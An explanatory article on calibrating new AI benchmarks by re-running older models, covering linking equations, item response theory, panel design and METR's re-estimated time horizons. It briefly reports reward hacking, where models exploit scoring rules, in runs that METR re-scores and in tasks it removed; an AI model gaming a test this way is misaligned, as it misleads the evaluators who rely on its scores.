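# Re-running older AI models to calibrate new evaluation methods

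## Why evaluators run old models on new tests

Evaluators check a new test by running it on models released months or years ago and comparing the results with those models' scores on earlier tests. They do this because tests of AI systems become outdated quickly. Models improve until nearly all of them score close to full marks, researchers find faulty questions, questions leak into training data, and laboratories replace the software that runs the tests. A new model therefore often takes a different test from its predecessor, and the difference between their scores reflects changes in both the model and the test.

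Bommasani, Liang and Lee, in *Language Models are Changing AI*, looked at the 405 datasets that the major papers on language models had used up to 2022 and found that Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM had none in common. HELM was the response, a grid of models and tests run under common conditions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Two models can be compared only if both have been run on the same test, they write, and often they have not.

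### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading them. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) defines benchmarking as comparing metrics for programs, models or systems to assess their relative performance, typically against a baseline. The comparison matters because a score of 60% means little until evaluators know how other models score on the same tasks under the same conditions.

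Those conditions are more numerous than they look. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score as an observation with several causes. With most of the subscripts removed, the equation is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score and θ is the model's underlying ability. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark, p is how the model is prompted or allowed to act, r is its computing budget for answering, j is the judge or grading procedure, and ε is chance. The equation lists what can change a score while the model stays the same, and Costa does not fit it to data.

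For an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps), p includes the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a working loop. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test through prompting, tools, budget and tuning. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, does this on a small development set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use that set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before they launch repeated runs on a separate, larger set of tasks. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists less obvious influences on results. A provider's content filter may block a request before the model sees it, and a grader that looks only at final answers may then record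 a failure. Parsers also differ in whether they accept a slightly malformed tool call.

A provider can change the model it serves without changing the model's name. Evaluators therefore prefer a snapshot, a dated version with its own name that the provider says will not change. METR (2026), for example, lists GPT-4 0314 and GPT-4 1106, two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, as separate models with separate results. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, ties each score to one model version under one setup and recommends a new run whenever the provider changes the served model. However, *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that a snapshot's name cannot rule out a silent change unless the provider also returns a fingerprint, an identifier that evaluators can check on every call.

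### A worked example

Suppose an old model scored 40% on the old test and a new model scores 60% on the new one, an apparent gain of 20 points. Evaluators then run the old model on the new test, and it scores 55%. On the same test, the new model is therefore 5 points better. The other 15 points came from changing the test, perhaps because the new one has easier questions, a better scaffold, or a grader that no longer rejects correct answers.

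It is tempting to stop there. But the new model can also take the old test, and suppose it gets 48%.

| | Old test | New test | Effect of changing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| New model | 48% | 60% | +12 |
| Effect of changing the model | +8 | +5 | |

On the old test the new model is 8 points better, and on the new test 5 points better. Both comparisons are like-for-like and neither contains a mistake. The original 20 points accordingly split in two ways:

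- Change the test first, then the model: 15 + 5 = 20.
- Change the model first, then the test: 8 + 12 = 20.

The splits disagree by 3 points because the new test raises the old model's score more than the new model's. Averaging them would give 6.5 points for the model and 13.5 for the test, but that is a convention, and no further run of these two models could confirm it. The splits also disagree in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), where the new model's gain is about 0.33 on the old test and 0.20 on the new. An evaluator who fills only three of the four cells gets one split and cannot calculate the other. The fourth cell is easy to skip because it means spending money on a test that evaluators have just abandoned.

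The split would be unique if the new test shifted every model's score by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues find that people commonly make this assumption implicitly when they add results from a revised benchmark to the bottom of an old ranking. They think it is a poor assumption because models are affected differently by the software around them. They advise running a common set of "anchor candidates" under both versions, on paired tasks where possible, and checking for rank reversals and effects on individual models as well as the average shift. If the shifts are roughly uniform and the ranking holds, maintainers may present the two versions as one linked series, with the evidence attached. Otherwise, they should treat the versions as separate.

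By that standard, the invented example is borderline. The models stay in the same order and their scores shift by similar amounts, 15 and 12 points, but two models are weak evidence. The 5-point gain on the new test could also easily be noise if the test had 100 questions, because the standard error of the difference between 55% and 60% would be about 7 points, treating the two results as independent.

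### Re-running, re-scoring and refitting

Evaluators can revise an old result more cheaply than by running the old model again, but which methods they can use depends on what they kept from the original evaluation.

Re-running a model means giving it a test again and collecting new answers. This requires a working model, so evaluators cannot re-run one that has been withdrawn. Re-running is the only one of these procedures that can show what an old model would have done with better tools, a larger budget or different questions. However, it introduces new randomness, so running a model twice on an unchanged test will usually produce two slightly different scores.

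Re-scoring means grading stored answers again under a changed rule. The model is not run again, so any change in the result comes from the grading. *Scoring What Matters* describes two AI judges, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen Flash, grading the same stored responses. In a separate check on 500 inputs that a judge called Max had already rated, a Flash judge returned 499 valid scores. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.937 and differed by an average of about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The two judges agreed closely, but this does not establish that either agrees with people. Reviewers at METR also re-score runs flagged for reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. They examine these runs and correct the grades.

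Refitting means recomputing estimates from stored scores with a changed statistical model, so it does not require the models' answers. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes its table of scores, which covers about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt is marked as a pass or a fail. Anyone who has such a table can try another statistical model on it in an afternoon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which pulls estimates away from extremes when data are sparse, and the published measurements changed as a result. METR thinks more elaborate alternatives, such as Bayesian models, are relatively unlikely to push the results outside their existing confidence intervals.

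### Panels, leaderboards, human baselines and anchor items

A panel of older models is a set of released models that evaluators rerun whenever a test or measurement method changes. Several familiar tools resemble it but don't serve the same purpose.

Most leaderboards only add new entries. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation, is unusually explicit about its policy of evaluating new models with the current graders and questions while permanently keeping older scores under the version that produced them. Scores within one version remain comparable. A reader comparing models across versions has only the equivalent of the 40% and 60% in the example above, without the old model's score on the new test or the new model's score on the old test.

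A human baseline measures tasks by how people perform on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled humans, totaling 2,529 hours, to establish how long its tasks take. These times help evaluators interpret a model's score, but they don't help with a change of scaffold, which affects the models' scores and not the human times.

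Anchor items are questions that test-makers keep unchanged in both versions of a test so that the results can be compared. A panel of models serves the same purpose by taking both tests. Psychometrics, the science of measuring ability through tests, calls this use of shared test-takers a common-person design. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this design. It divides a large pool of questions into separate subsets, estimates difficulty within each, and then brings the subsets onto one scale, which it can do because every model answered every question. Researchers use "anchor" for both shared questions and shared test-takers, and the anchor candidates of Zhu and colleagues are models.

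### What evaluators want from the comparison

Evaluators run old models on new tests partly to find errors in earlier assessments. If an old model scored 40% on the first test and scores 55% on the new one, the first test may have understated its ability because the grader was broken or the budget was too small. The new test may also simply be easier, so evaluators have to change one component at a time to find the cause. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) cites evidence that trivial formatting changes can swing a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and proposes that every score carry a validity window, after which evaluators should test again. An understated score can have practical consequences because, as Kwa and colleagues note, many leading developers have committed to using measured capabilities to decide which safeguards their models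 need.

Re-running old models also helps evaluators track progress over time. Claims about the speed of AI progress rely on a trend line through models from several years, and changing the test partway through can change the line's slope even when the pace of progress stays the same. Much of the argument concerns the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time humans need for a task, then finding where the curve crosses 50%. To try to keep the trend line continuous, METR has re-estimated older models' time horizons, and Epoch AI has built an index from overlapping test results.

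The last reason evaluators re-run old models is to separate the effect of better methods from that of more capable models. A developer who releases a new model with a new scaffold can truthfully report that the new combination does more than the old one. Zhu and colleagues accept this as a comparison of complete systems, but it does not show that the model itself improved. To find that out, someone also has to test the old model with the new scaffold.

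### How fixed the panels are

Most of the model sets in use are looser than a strict panel, which would be a published list that stays the same from one revision to the next. METR calls the models behind its old and new trends "mostly overlapping but not identical", and Epoch AI uses whatever overlap exists.

A frozen list does exist for translation between Japanese and English. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, name 20 models, which they picked by hand from nearly 200 so that the win rates climb in steps of roughly 5 points from about 2% to about 96%. A newcomer translates 70 items, and an AI judge compares each translation with those of all 20 models, which makes 1,400 comparisons. The old models do not run again: their stored translations stand in for them. (The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is itself one of the 20, with the second-highest win rate, which at least raises the question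 of whether it favours its own work.)

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, come closer to the strict sense. They keep nine reference models and have each attempt every new test item 40 times. The pass rates place the item's difficulty on the existing scale, so the test can grow without starting over. The method assumes that the nine models span the abilities of future models, which Wang and colleagues concede they cannot guarantee. When all nine always fail an item, the results give almost no information about its difficulty, and more of the useful items become like this as models improve. Maintainers can add stronger models and lose some continuity, or keep the same nine and lose precision at the top of the scale. Costa's solution, so far only a proposal, is to design the set in advance, with models spread across the previous range of scores and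 across model families, and to reuse a panel of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep.

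## How shared models link two tests, and how many are needed

Whether nine or twenty reference models are enough depends on what evaluators want to calculate from them. Usually they want a rule that converts a model's score on the old test into the score it would have received on the new one. AI evaluators have borrowed most of their methods for this from exam boards, which needed such rules long before because they write a new exam every year and still have to treat each year's candidates alike.

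### Equating and linking

"Equating" means converting scores between parallel forms, versions of an exam that cover the same material at nearly the same difficulty. If it works, candidates have no reason to care which version they sat. "Linking" is the broader term and includes tests that differ in content, difficulty or format. A link can predict scores well on average, but an individual candidate may still do much better on one test than on the other, so the scores are not interchangeable. Replacing an AI benchmark nearly always calls for linking rather than equating, because evaluators usually want a harder or different test.

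Both kinds of conversion need shared test-takers or anchor items. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the anchor items, they are probably more able, and the exam board can adjust for that before attributing the remaining difference in scores to the exam.

Exam boards mostly prefer shared questions to shared test-takers, because people get tired and learn from the first exam before they sit the second. Neither happens to a snapshot of a model, so giving it both tests takes little more than computing time. Shared questions are also riskier for AI than for schools. Once a question is public, it can end up in the training data of the next generation of models, which makes it easier for them for reasons unrelated to ability. A model whose training ended before anyone wrote the new questions cannot have memorised them.

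### The linking equation

A simple link has the form

g(new) = a + b·g(old)

Here "new" and "old" are one model's scores on the two tests, and g is the scale on which the evaluator compares them, such as plain percentages or logarithms. The evaluator estimates a and b from the shared models.

If b = 1, changing the test shifts every model by the same amount, a, on that scale. The new test widens the gaps between models if b is above 1 and narrows them if b is below 1. Trends scale by the same factor, so if b = 1.2, the same models show 20% faster progress on the new test.

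In the earlier example with two models, the slope was 5/8 in percentage points, which is why the two ways of splitting the gain disagreed. But a line can be drawn through any two points, so two models can't show whether the relationship is linear.

Evaluators can estimate b by least squares or by matching the panel's mean and standard deviation on the two tests, which makes b the ratio of the standard deviations. Psychometricians call the second method the mean-sigma method. With thousands of test-takers, they can also match percentile ranks, which allows a curved conversion, but half a dozen models are too few to fit a curve.

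For pass rates, g is often the logit, or log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The reason comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies the simplest of these, the Rasch model, to language models. In the Rasch model, logit(p) = θ − d, where p is the chance that a language model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d. A common extension adds a factor k for how sharply that chance rises with ability, so that logit(p) = k(θ − d).

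Suppose, to keep things simple, that all questions on a test have the same k and d. Writing the equation once for each test and eliminating θ gives

logit(new) = k_new·(d_old − d_new) + (k_new/k_old)·logit(old)

This has the same form as the link. The intercept a reflects the difference in difficulty, and the slope b measures how sharply the new test separates strong models from weak ones compared with the old test. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the relationship is only roughly linear. In the extreme case where half the questions are trivial and half are impossible, every model scores 50% and the slope against any other test is zero, however good the individual questions are.

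### A worked example with three models

Suppose that a panel of three models takes both tests.

| | Old test | New test | Old test, logit | New test, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 10% | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Model B | 50% | 27% | 0.00 | −0.99 |
| Model C | 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Least squares on the logit scale gives b ≈ 0.94 and a ≈ −0.93. The mean-sigma method gives the same slope to two decimals. The new test is therefore about one logit harder, and it spreads the models almost as widely as the old one.

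A newer model scores 75% on the new test and has never taken the old one. Its logit on the new test is 1.10, and solving the equation for its logit on the old test gives (1.10 + 0.93)/0.94 ≈ 2.16, or a score of about 90%.

The choice of scale matters. In plain percentages, the best-fitting line through the same three models has a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of −9.3, and it converts the newer model's 75% into an impossible score of 101% on the old test.

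The 90% is an extrapolation even on the logit scale, because no panel model scored above 60% on the new test. The three points lie close to their line, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval for b still runs from about 0.42 to 1.46. Those two slopes would put the newer model at 99% and 80% on the old test, a range that doesn't include the sampling error in each score.

Panels of older models nearly always have this problem. Evaluators mostly want to place models stronger than any in the panel, but they know the link best within the panel's range of ability. They can fix this by giving the new model the old test too, which makes it one of the shared models. This stops working once new models score close to full marks on the old test, which is often the reason for replacing it.

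### Where the assumptions fail

The linking equation assumes that both tests measure a single underlying ability, so two models that tie on the old test should also tie on the new one, apart from chance. If the old test rewards factual recall and the new one rewards sustained tool use, models trained for tool use will score higher on the new test than the equation predicts. With only six or seven shared models, this pattern cannot be distinguished from noise.

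Larger collections of models make it possible to check how many separate abilities lie behind the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does this by fitting item response models to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Estimating more abilities takes more data, however. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports poor fit on all five benchmarks for TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method for shortening benchmarks that estimates up to 15 abilities from 395 models. Anything above 0.10 on the error statistic counts as poor, and the values were in the hundreds. This looks more like a failed calculation than a somewhat poor fit. The paper's own one-ability model, calibrated on far more models, had acceptable or good fit on all five benchmarks.

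Linking also assumes that a question is equally hard for old and new models of equal ability. Psychometricians call violations of this assumption "differential item functioning". For example, if the old test leaked after the panel models' training ended, a new model will do better on it than the link predicts. The higher score can be a warning sign, but only if someone runs the new model on the old test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* tests the assumption more directly by applying its estimates of question difficulty to newer models and to model families left out of the calibration. The estimates carried over "reasonably well", which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they will hold for models several generations ahead.

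A model in the panel can also change if its provider alters it without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports some success in detecting this. A changed model may get an unexpected mix of easy questions wrong and hard ones right, even if its total score barely moves.

#### Floors and ceilings

A link also needs scores that can still move. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives about 25%, so a model at 25% might be slightly too weak for the test or hopelessly too weak. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* builds this floor into its formula for the chance of a correct answer:

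p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

The constant c is the success rate of a very weak model on that question. With c = 0.25, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% once guessing is removed. Taking the logit of the raw 40% will make weak models look stronger and more alike than they are.

At the other end, the logit scale magnifies tiny differences. A rise from 98% to 99% is as large in logits as a rise from 50% to 67%, but on a 100-question test it is only one more correct answer. Errors in the answer key make this worse, because even a perfect model can then score below 100%.

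*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* handles both ends by removing data. It drops the weakest 0.1% of models, whose near-zero results destabilise the estimates, and questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time on average. It also drops questions on which success has almost no correlation with a model's total score. This is sensible for a single calibration, but in a test that has to last for years, removing the easiest questions raises the lowest ability the test can measure and may leave too few questions that the oldest models in the panel can answer.

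METR's time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, which has too few tasks that long. To illustrate the problem, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon in March 2026, and changed them so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, and there were too few very long tasks to hold the point where it crosses 50% in place. A link between two tests is fragile in the same way if it relies on such a model at its top end.

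#### Error on both axes

Ordinary least squares treats the old scores as exact, but they contain noise, which pulls the estimated slope towards zero. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance in the panel's old scores, a true slope of 1 will be estimated at about 0.9. An evaluator could then wrongly report that the new test compresses differences between models.

The noise can be large. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Deming regression, which allows for error in both variables, corrects the slope if the evaluator knows roughly the relative size of the two errors. Running the regression in both directions is a simpler check, because the corrected slope normally lies between the two results.

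### Costa's audit of two links

Costa tried these ideas on real benchmark revisions in a single-author preprint from August 2026. The preprint audits the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, and two of its tests cover links between an old benchmark and its successor.

One of them links METR's original task suite to the revised suite introduced in January 2026. Costa found seven models with time horizons on both suites and fitted a line to the base-2 logarithms of those horizons. The slope is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with ten times another's horizon on the old suite would have about sixteen times the other's horizon on the new one. The interval just excludes 1, so on this evidence the change of suite did more than shift every model's horizon by the same percentage. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different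 mix of difficulty, which could have this effect.

The exact slope depends on which version of METR's data is used. A plain fit to the seven models with both values in METR's January 2026 table gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa cites METR's web page as of 12 August 2026, after METR had corrected its regularisation mistake. That mistake had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so correcting the new suite's figures should flatten the line. That probably explains Costa's lower slope, though the preprint doesn't confirm it. The gap is small next to the margin of error in either case.

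A bigger worry is how few models the result depends on. In the January table, five of the seven models have old horizons between 56 and 289 minutes, and the other two, both versions of GPT-4, are far below them at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. Without the two GPT-4s, the slope drops to 1.03, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. Costa left out each model in turn and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but this check always keeps at least one GPT-4 in the data, so it cannot detect a problem that both versions share. Seven models spread this way are not enough to tell whether the new suite stretches the scale or is just unusually hard for GPT-4.

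Error in the old scores seems to matter less here. Running the January regression in the other direction gives a slope of 1.28, close to 1.26. However, the two suites share many tasks, and errors from those tasks affect both estimates alike and do not show up as scatter.

#### MMLU and MMLU-Pro under four scales

Costa also linked MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models that had scores on both. He fitted the line on four scales: the logit, the similar probit (which uses the normal distribution), plain percentages and the logarithm of the percentage. The last column of the table shows the slope each scale would give in an invented case where two models score 80% and 90% on an old test and the new test is exactly one logit harder for both.

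| Scale | Slope, MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Slope from an exact one-logit shift |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| Probit | 1.043 | 1.12 |
| Percentage | 1.312 | 1.73 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 | 2.16 |

On the logit and probit scales, every model scores lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU by roughly the same amount. On the percentage scale, the gaps between models are about a third wider on MMLU-Pro, and on the logarithmic scale they are almost twice as wide. The invented column follows the same pattern, although its only change is a uniform increase in difficulty. The two models both score near the top of the old test, and the harder test moves them to the middle, where the same difference in ability produces a larger difference in percentage points. Their gap grows from 10 points to 17.3 (59.5% against 76.8%). A claim that a new benchmark "separates models better" may therefore only reflect the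 choice of scale.

Costa presents the comparison as a stress test of the assumptions behind linking, not as an equating study. He rightly does not conclude that the logit is correct and that the two tests differ by a simple shift. The logit is a natural choice for scores between 0 and 100%, but so is the probit. MMLU-Pro also uses a different selection of questions, requires more reasoning and offers up to ten answers instead of four, which lowers the score from guessing from 25% to about 10%, and none of the four scales corrects for that.

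The confidence interval for the logit slope is also wide, from 0.793 to 1.159, so the results from these six models are consistent with a new test that compresses the gaps between models by a fifth or stretches them by 15%.

#### How many models a slope needs

Costa calculated the statistical power of both his links, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which both links reach only when the true slope differs from 1 by about 0.25 or more. For a difference as large as the one he observed between METR's suites, the power is about 63%. Studies with modest power tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because overestimates are more likely to be statistically significant. For the tiny difference in the MMLU link, the power is about 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate, so that analysis would very likely have shown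 no significant departure from 1 whether or not a small one existed.

Costa estimates that an evaluator would need 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link to detect a 10% departure with 80% power. Both figures assume that new models would scatter around the line as much as the existing ones and cover the same spread of scores. He calls the figures illustrations, and they are probably too low because his method ignores noise in the old scores. That noise alone can produce an apparent departure of 10%, as calculated above, and adding models doesn't remove it.

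Still, a departure of 10% is worth detecting, because it would change a doubling time of 130 days to 117 or 143. Evaluators who publish doubling times to the nearest day need a far more precise link between tests than six or seven shared models can provide.

### Which models to choose

Costa's numbers depend on who is in the panel as well as on its size. The standard error of the slope is approximately

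σ/(s·√n)

where n is the number of shared models, σ is their scatter around the line and s is the standard deviation of their old scores on the chosen scale. Doubling the spread of scores helps as much as quadrupling the number of models. An evaluator who can afford only ten models should therefore choose some weak and some strong ones, while staying clear of the floor and ceiling of both tests. A few should fall in the middle, because a panel with models only at the two ends cannot show whether the true relationship bends.

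The panel should also include models from several developers. The formula treats each model as independent evidence, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. All seven models in METR's January table come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two that most affect the slope are versions of the same model.

Open-weight models would help with both problems. None of the 35 in Costa's record has a time horizon from METR's current suite, but METR's update log lists measurements of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking from before that suite came out. Half of the data for those links therefore already exists, and running the three models on the current suite would supply the rest.

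#### Panels that calibrate every question

Some evaluators want to know the difficulty of each question as well as a slope. They can then give a new model a small, well-chosen selection of questions and place it on the same scale as models that answered all of them. But this means estimating two or three numbers for every question, which requires a larger panel of models.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, with 90% for calibration and the rest for testing. It calibrates groups of questions separately, then puts them on one scale with the mean-sigma method from the three-model example, using thousands of shared models instead of three. On HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test with 5,600 questions in this version, adaptive testing needs about 41 questions to estimate a model's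 ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3.

Ranking models by estimated ability instead of plain accuracy moves between 23% and 31% of them by more than ten places, because the method gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Ten places is a small shift among 3,000 models, but evaluators who make this switch have changed the measurement, so they also need to convert the panel's old results to estimated ability.

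Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, manage with far fewer models. They deal with a set of benchmarks that grows over time, where re-estimating everything after each addition would be expensive and would also shift the scale, so that old ability estimates stop being comparable. Their solution is fixed-parameter calibration, a standard method in educational testing:

1. A group of reference models answers the first benchmark, and the evaluator estimates the difficulty and sharpness of each question.
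2. The evaluator picks about 100 representative questions as anchor items and freezes their estimates.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, the evaluator uses the reference models' answers to estimate its questions while the frozen values keep the scale in place. The new benchmark then contributes anchor items of its own.
4. A new model answers only the anchor items, and the evaluator predicts its score on everything else.

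This combines the two designs from educational testing. Reference models connect each new benchmark to the old ones, and anchor items connect each new model to the scale. Habba and colleagues tried it on six benchmarks with 395 models and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. With 100 anchor items per benchmark, predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the predicted ranking correlated at 0.9 or higher with the full ranking.

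Twenty-five reference models were enough for the MMLU subjects, but on the six benchmarks the errors were unstable with 25 and became reliable only at about 100. The MMLU subjects come from one exam with one format, which may explain the difference. If so, an evaluator who is replacing a test with a very different one should plan for about 100.

The benefit of the statistics is less clear. With 100 anchor items on the six benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.94, against 0.91 for simply averaging 100 random questions. On the MMLU subjects with 25 or 50 questions, the rank correlation was about 0.01 higher for random selection. The method predicted the scores themselves more accurately, especially with few anchor items. Habba and colleagues also only simulated the passage of time, by adding existing benchmarks in random order, so their results provide little evidence about whether estimates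 from old models remain valid for much stronger ones.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn more generally that psychometricians designed their estimation tools for exams with many test-takers and relatively few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. They compared four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods can become impossible to run on large benchmarks, and the faster ones can give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there are few models or when the models' abilities do not follow a bell curve.

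An even spread of models from weak to strong gives the most precise slope, but it isn't a bell curve, and a panel of 20 or 30 models is small by the standards of item response theory. I would not expect one small panel to work well for both estimating the slope and fitting an item response model.

 

#### Why mid-ranking models suit AI graders

A study of AI graders seems to recommend the opposite of a wide spread. Many benchmarks for open-ended writing and problem-solving have an AI judge compare each model's answer with that of one fixed comparison model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the comparison model on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. They then checked each resulting ranking against a ranking based on comparing every pair of models.

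Comparison models from the middle of the field gave the best rankings, and those from the top and bottom gave the worst. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the mid-level Gemma 3 27B was the best comparison model, with a rank correlation of 0.957. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst, at 0.818. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. To detect that one model beats another 55% of the time, an evaluator using o3 would need 1,372 prompts, almost twice as many as the benchmark has.

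The advice doesn't apply directly to panels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues study a single comparison model and outcomes that are little more than wins and losses, whereas each of a panel's many members has its own score on two tests. A panel made up entirely of mid-ranking models would have almost no spread, so its slope would be close to worthless. Their result rests on the fact that a comparison that always comes out the same way provides no information, and this also applies to panels. It rules out models that fail or pass nearly everything on either test, but a weak model that still solves a fifth of the tasks is among a panel's most useful members.

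A model that ranks in the middle today will be near the bottom in a year or two, and a judge will then prefer almost every new model to it. Evaluators who rely on one comparison model will therefore have to replace it. To keep their scores comparable, they need to run the old and new comparison models side by side for at least one round.

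## METR's re-estimates of older models' time horizons

In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and the software that runs them. It calls the new version Time Horizon 1.1 and the original, from March 2025, Time Horizon 1.0. METR also published new estimates for 14 older models under the new version. These imply faster progress than the original estimates over the same years, so anyone who forecasts from the trend needs to know what caused the difference.

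### How METR computes a horizon

Every task in METR's suite has a length, which is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. If people have completed the task under timed conditions, METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times. Otherwise a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

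p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of one hour has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's observed passes and failures most likely.

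The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a β of about 0.86.

METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because a model that can do one can often do the others. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

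METR computes confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It samples task families with replacement, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample and measures how much the horizon varies. The intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. They show how much a horizon might change with a new set of similar tasks, and they are too wide for judging whether two runs on the same tasks differ.

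### What changed in January 2026

METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it altered another 53. All the additions come from HCAST, its collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and passed METR's quality checks after the original suite was assembled. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

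Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of human time, and another 13 got both. METR can account for a new human time by refitting the curve to older models' stored scores, but a redefined task is a different task, so those models have to attempt it again.

By subtraction, 102 tasks are identical in both suites, which is 45% of the new suite. Many of these are probably very short, since both suites have 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. If METR altered none of those 66, only 36 of the 162 longer tasks in the new suite are unchanged.

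The biggest change is in the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times its estimated horizon and is now 2.3 times. However, METR has timed human completions for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the other 26. In the old suite, it had timed completions for 6 of the 14.

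METR also moved from Vivaria, software it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed the models' scaffold and prompts.

#### Fourteen of 33 models

Thirty-three models had horizons on the old suite, and METR re-estimated 14 of them. It gives three reasons for leaving models out:

- Some were no longer publicly available.
- Some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold that lets a model call tools.
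- Some were far from the frontier when they came out, so they were unlikely to affect the trend.

METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models. METR had not yet moved to Inspect, so it ran them on Vivaria. Their estimates therefore use the 1.1 tasks but not the 1.1 software.

The third reason makes sense as a way to save money, but it assumes a model's position relative to the frontier would be about the same on the new suite. The published values don't fully support that assumption, since some models' time horizon estimates changed by more than half.

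### The old and new values

Seven models in METR's January table have a value on both suites. The horizons and their 95% confidence intervals are in minutes.

| | Old horizon | New horizon | Change | Old interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
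| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

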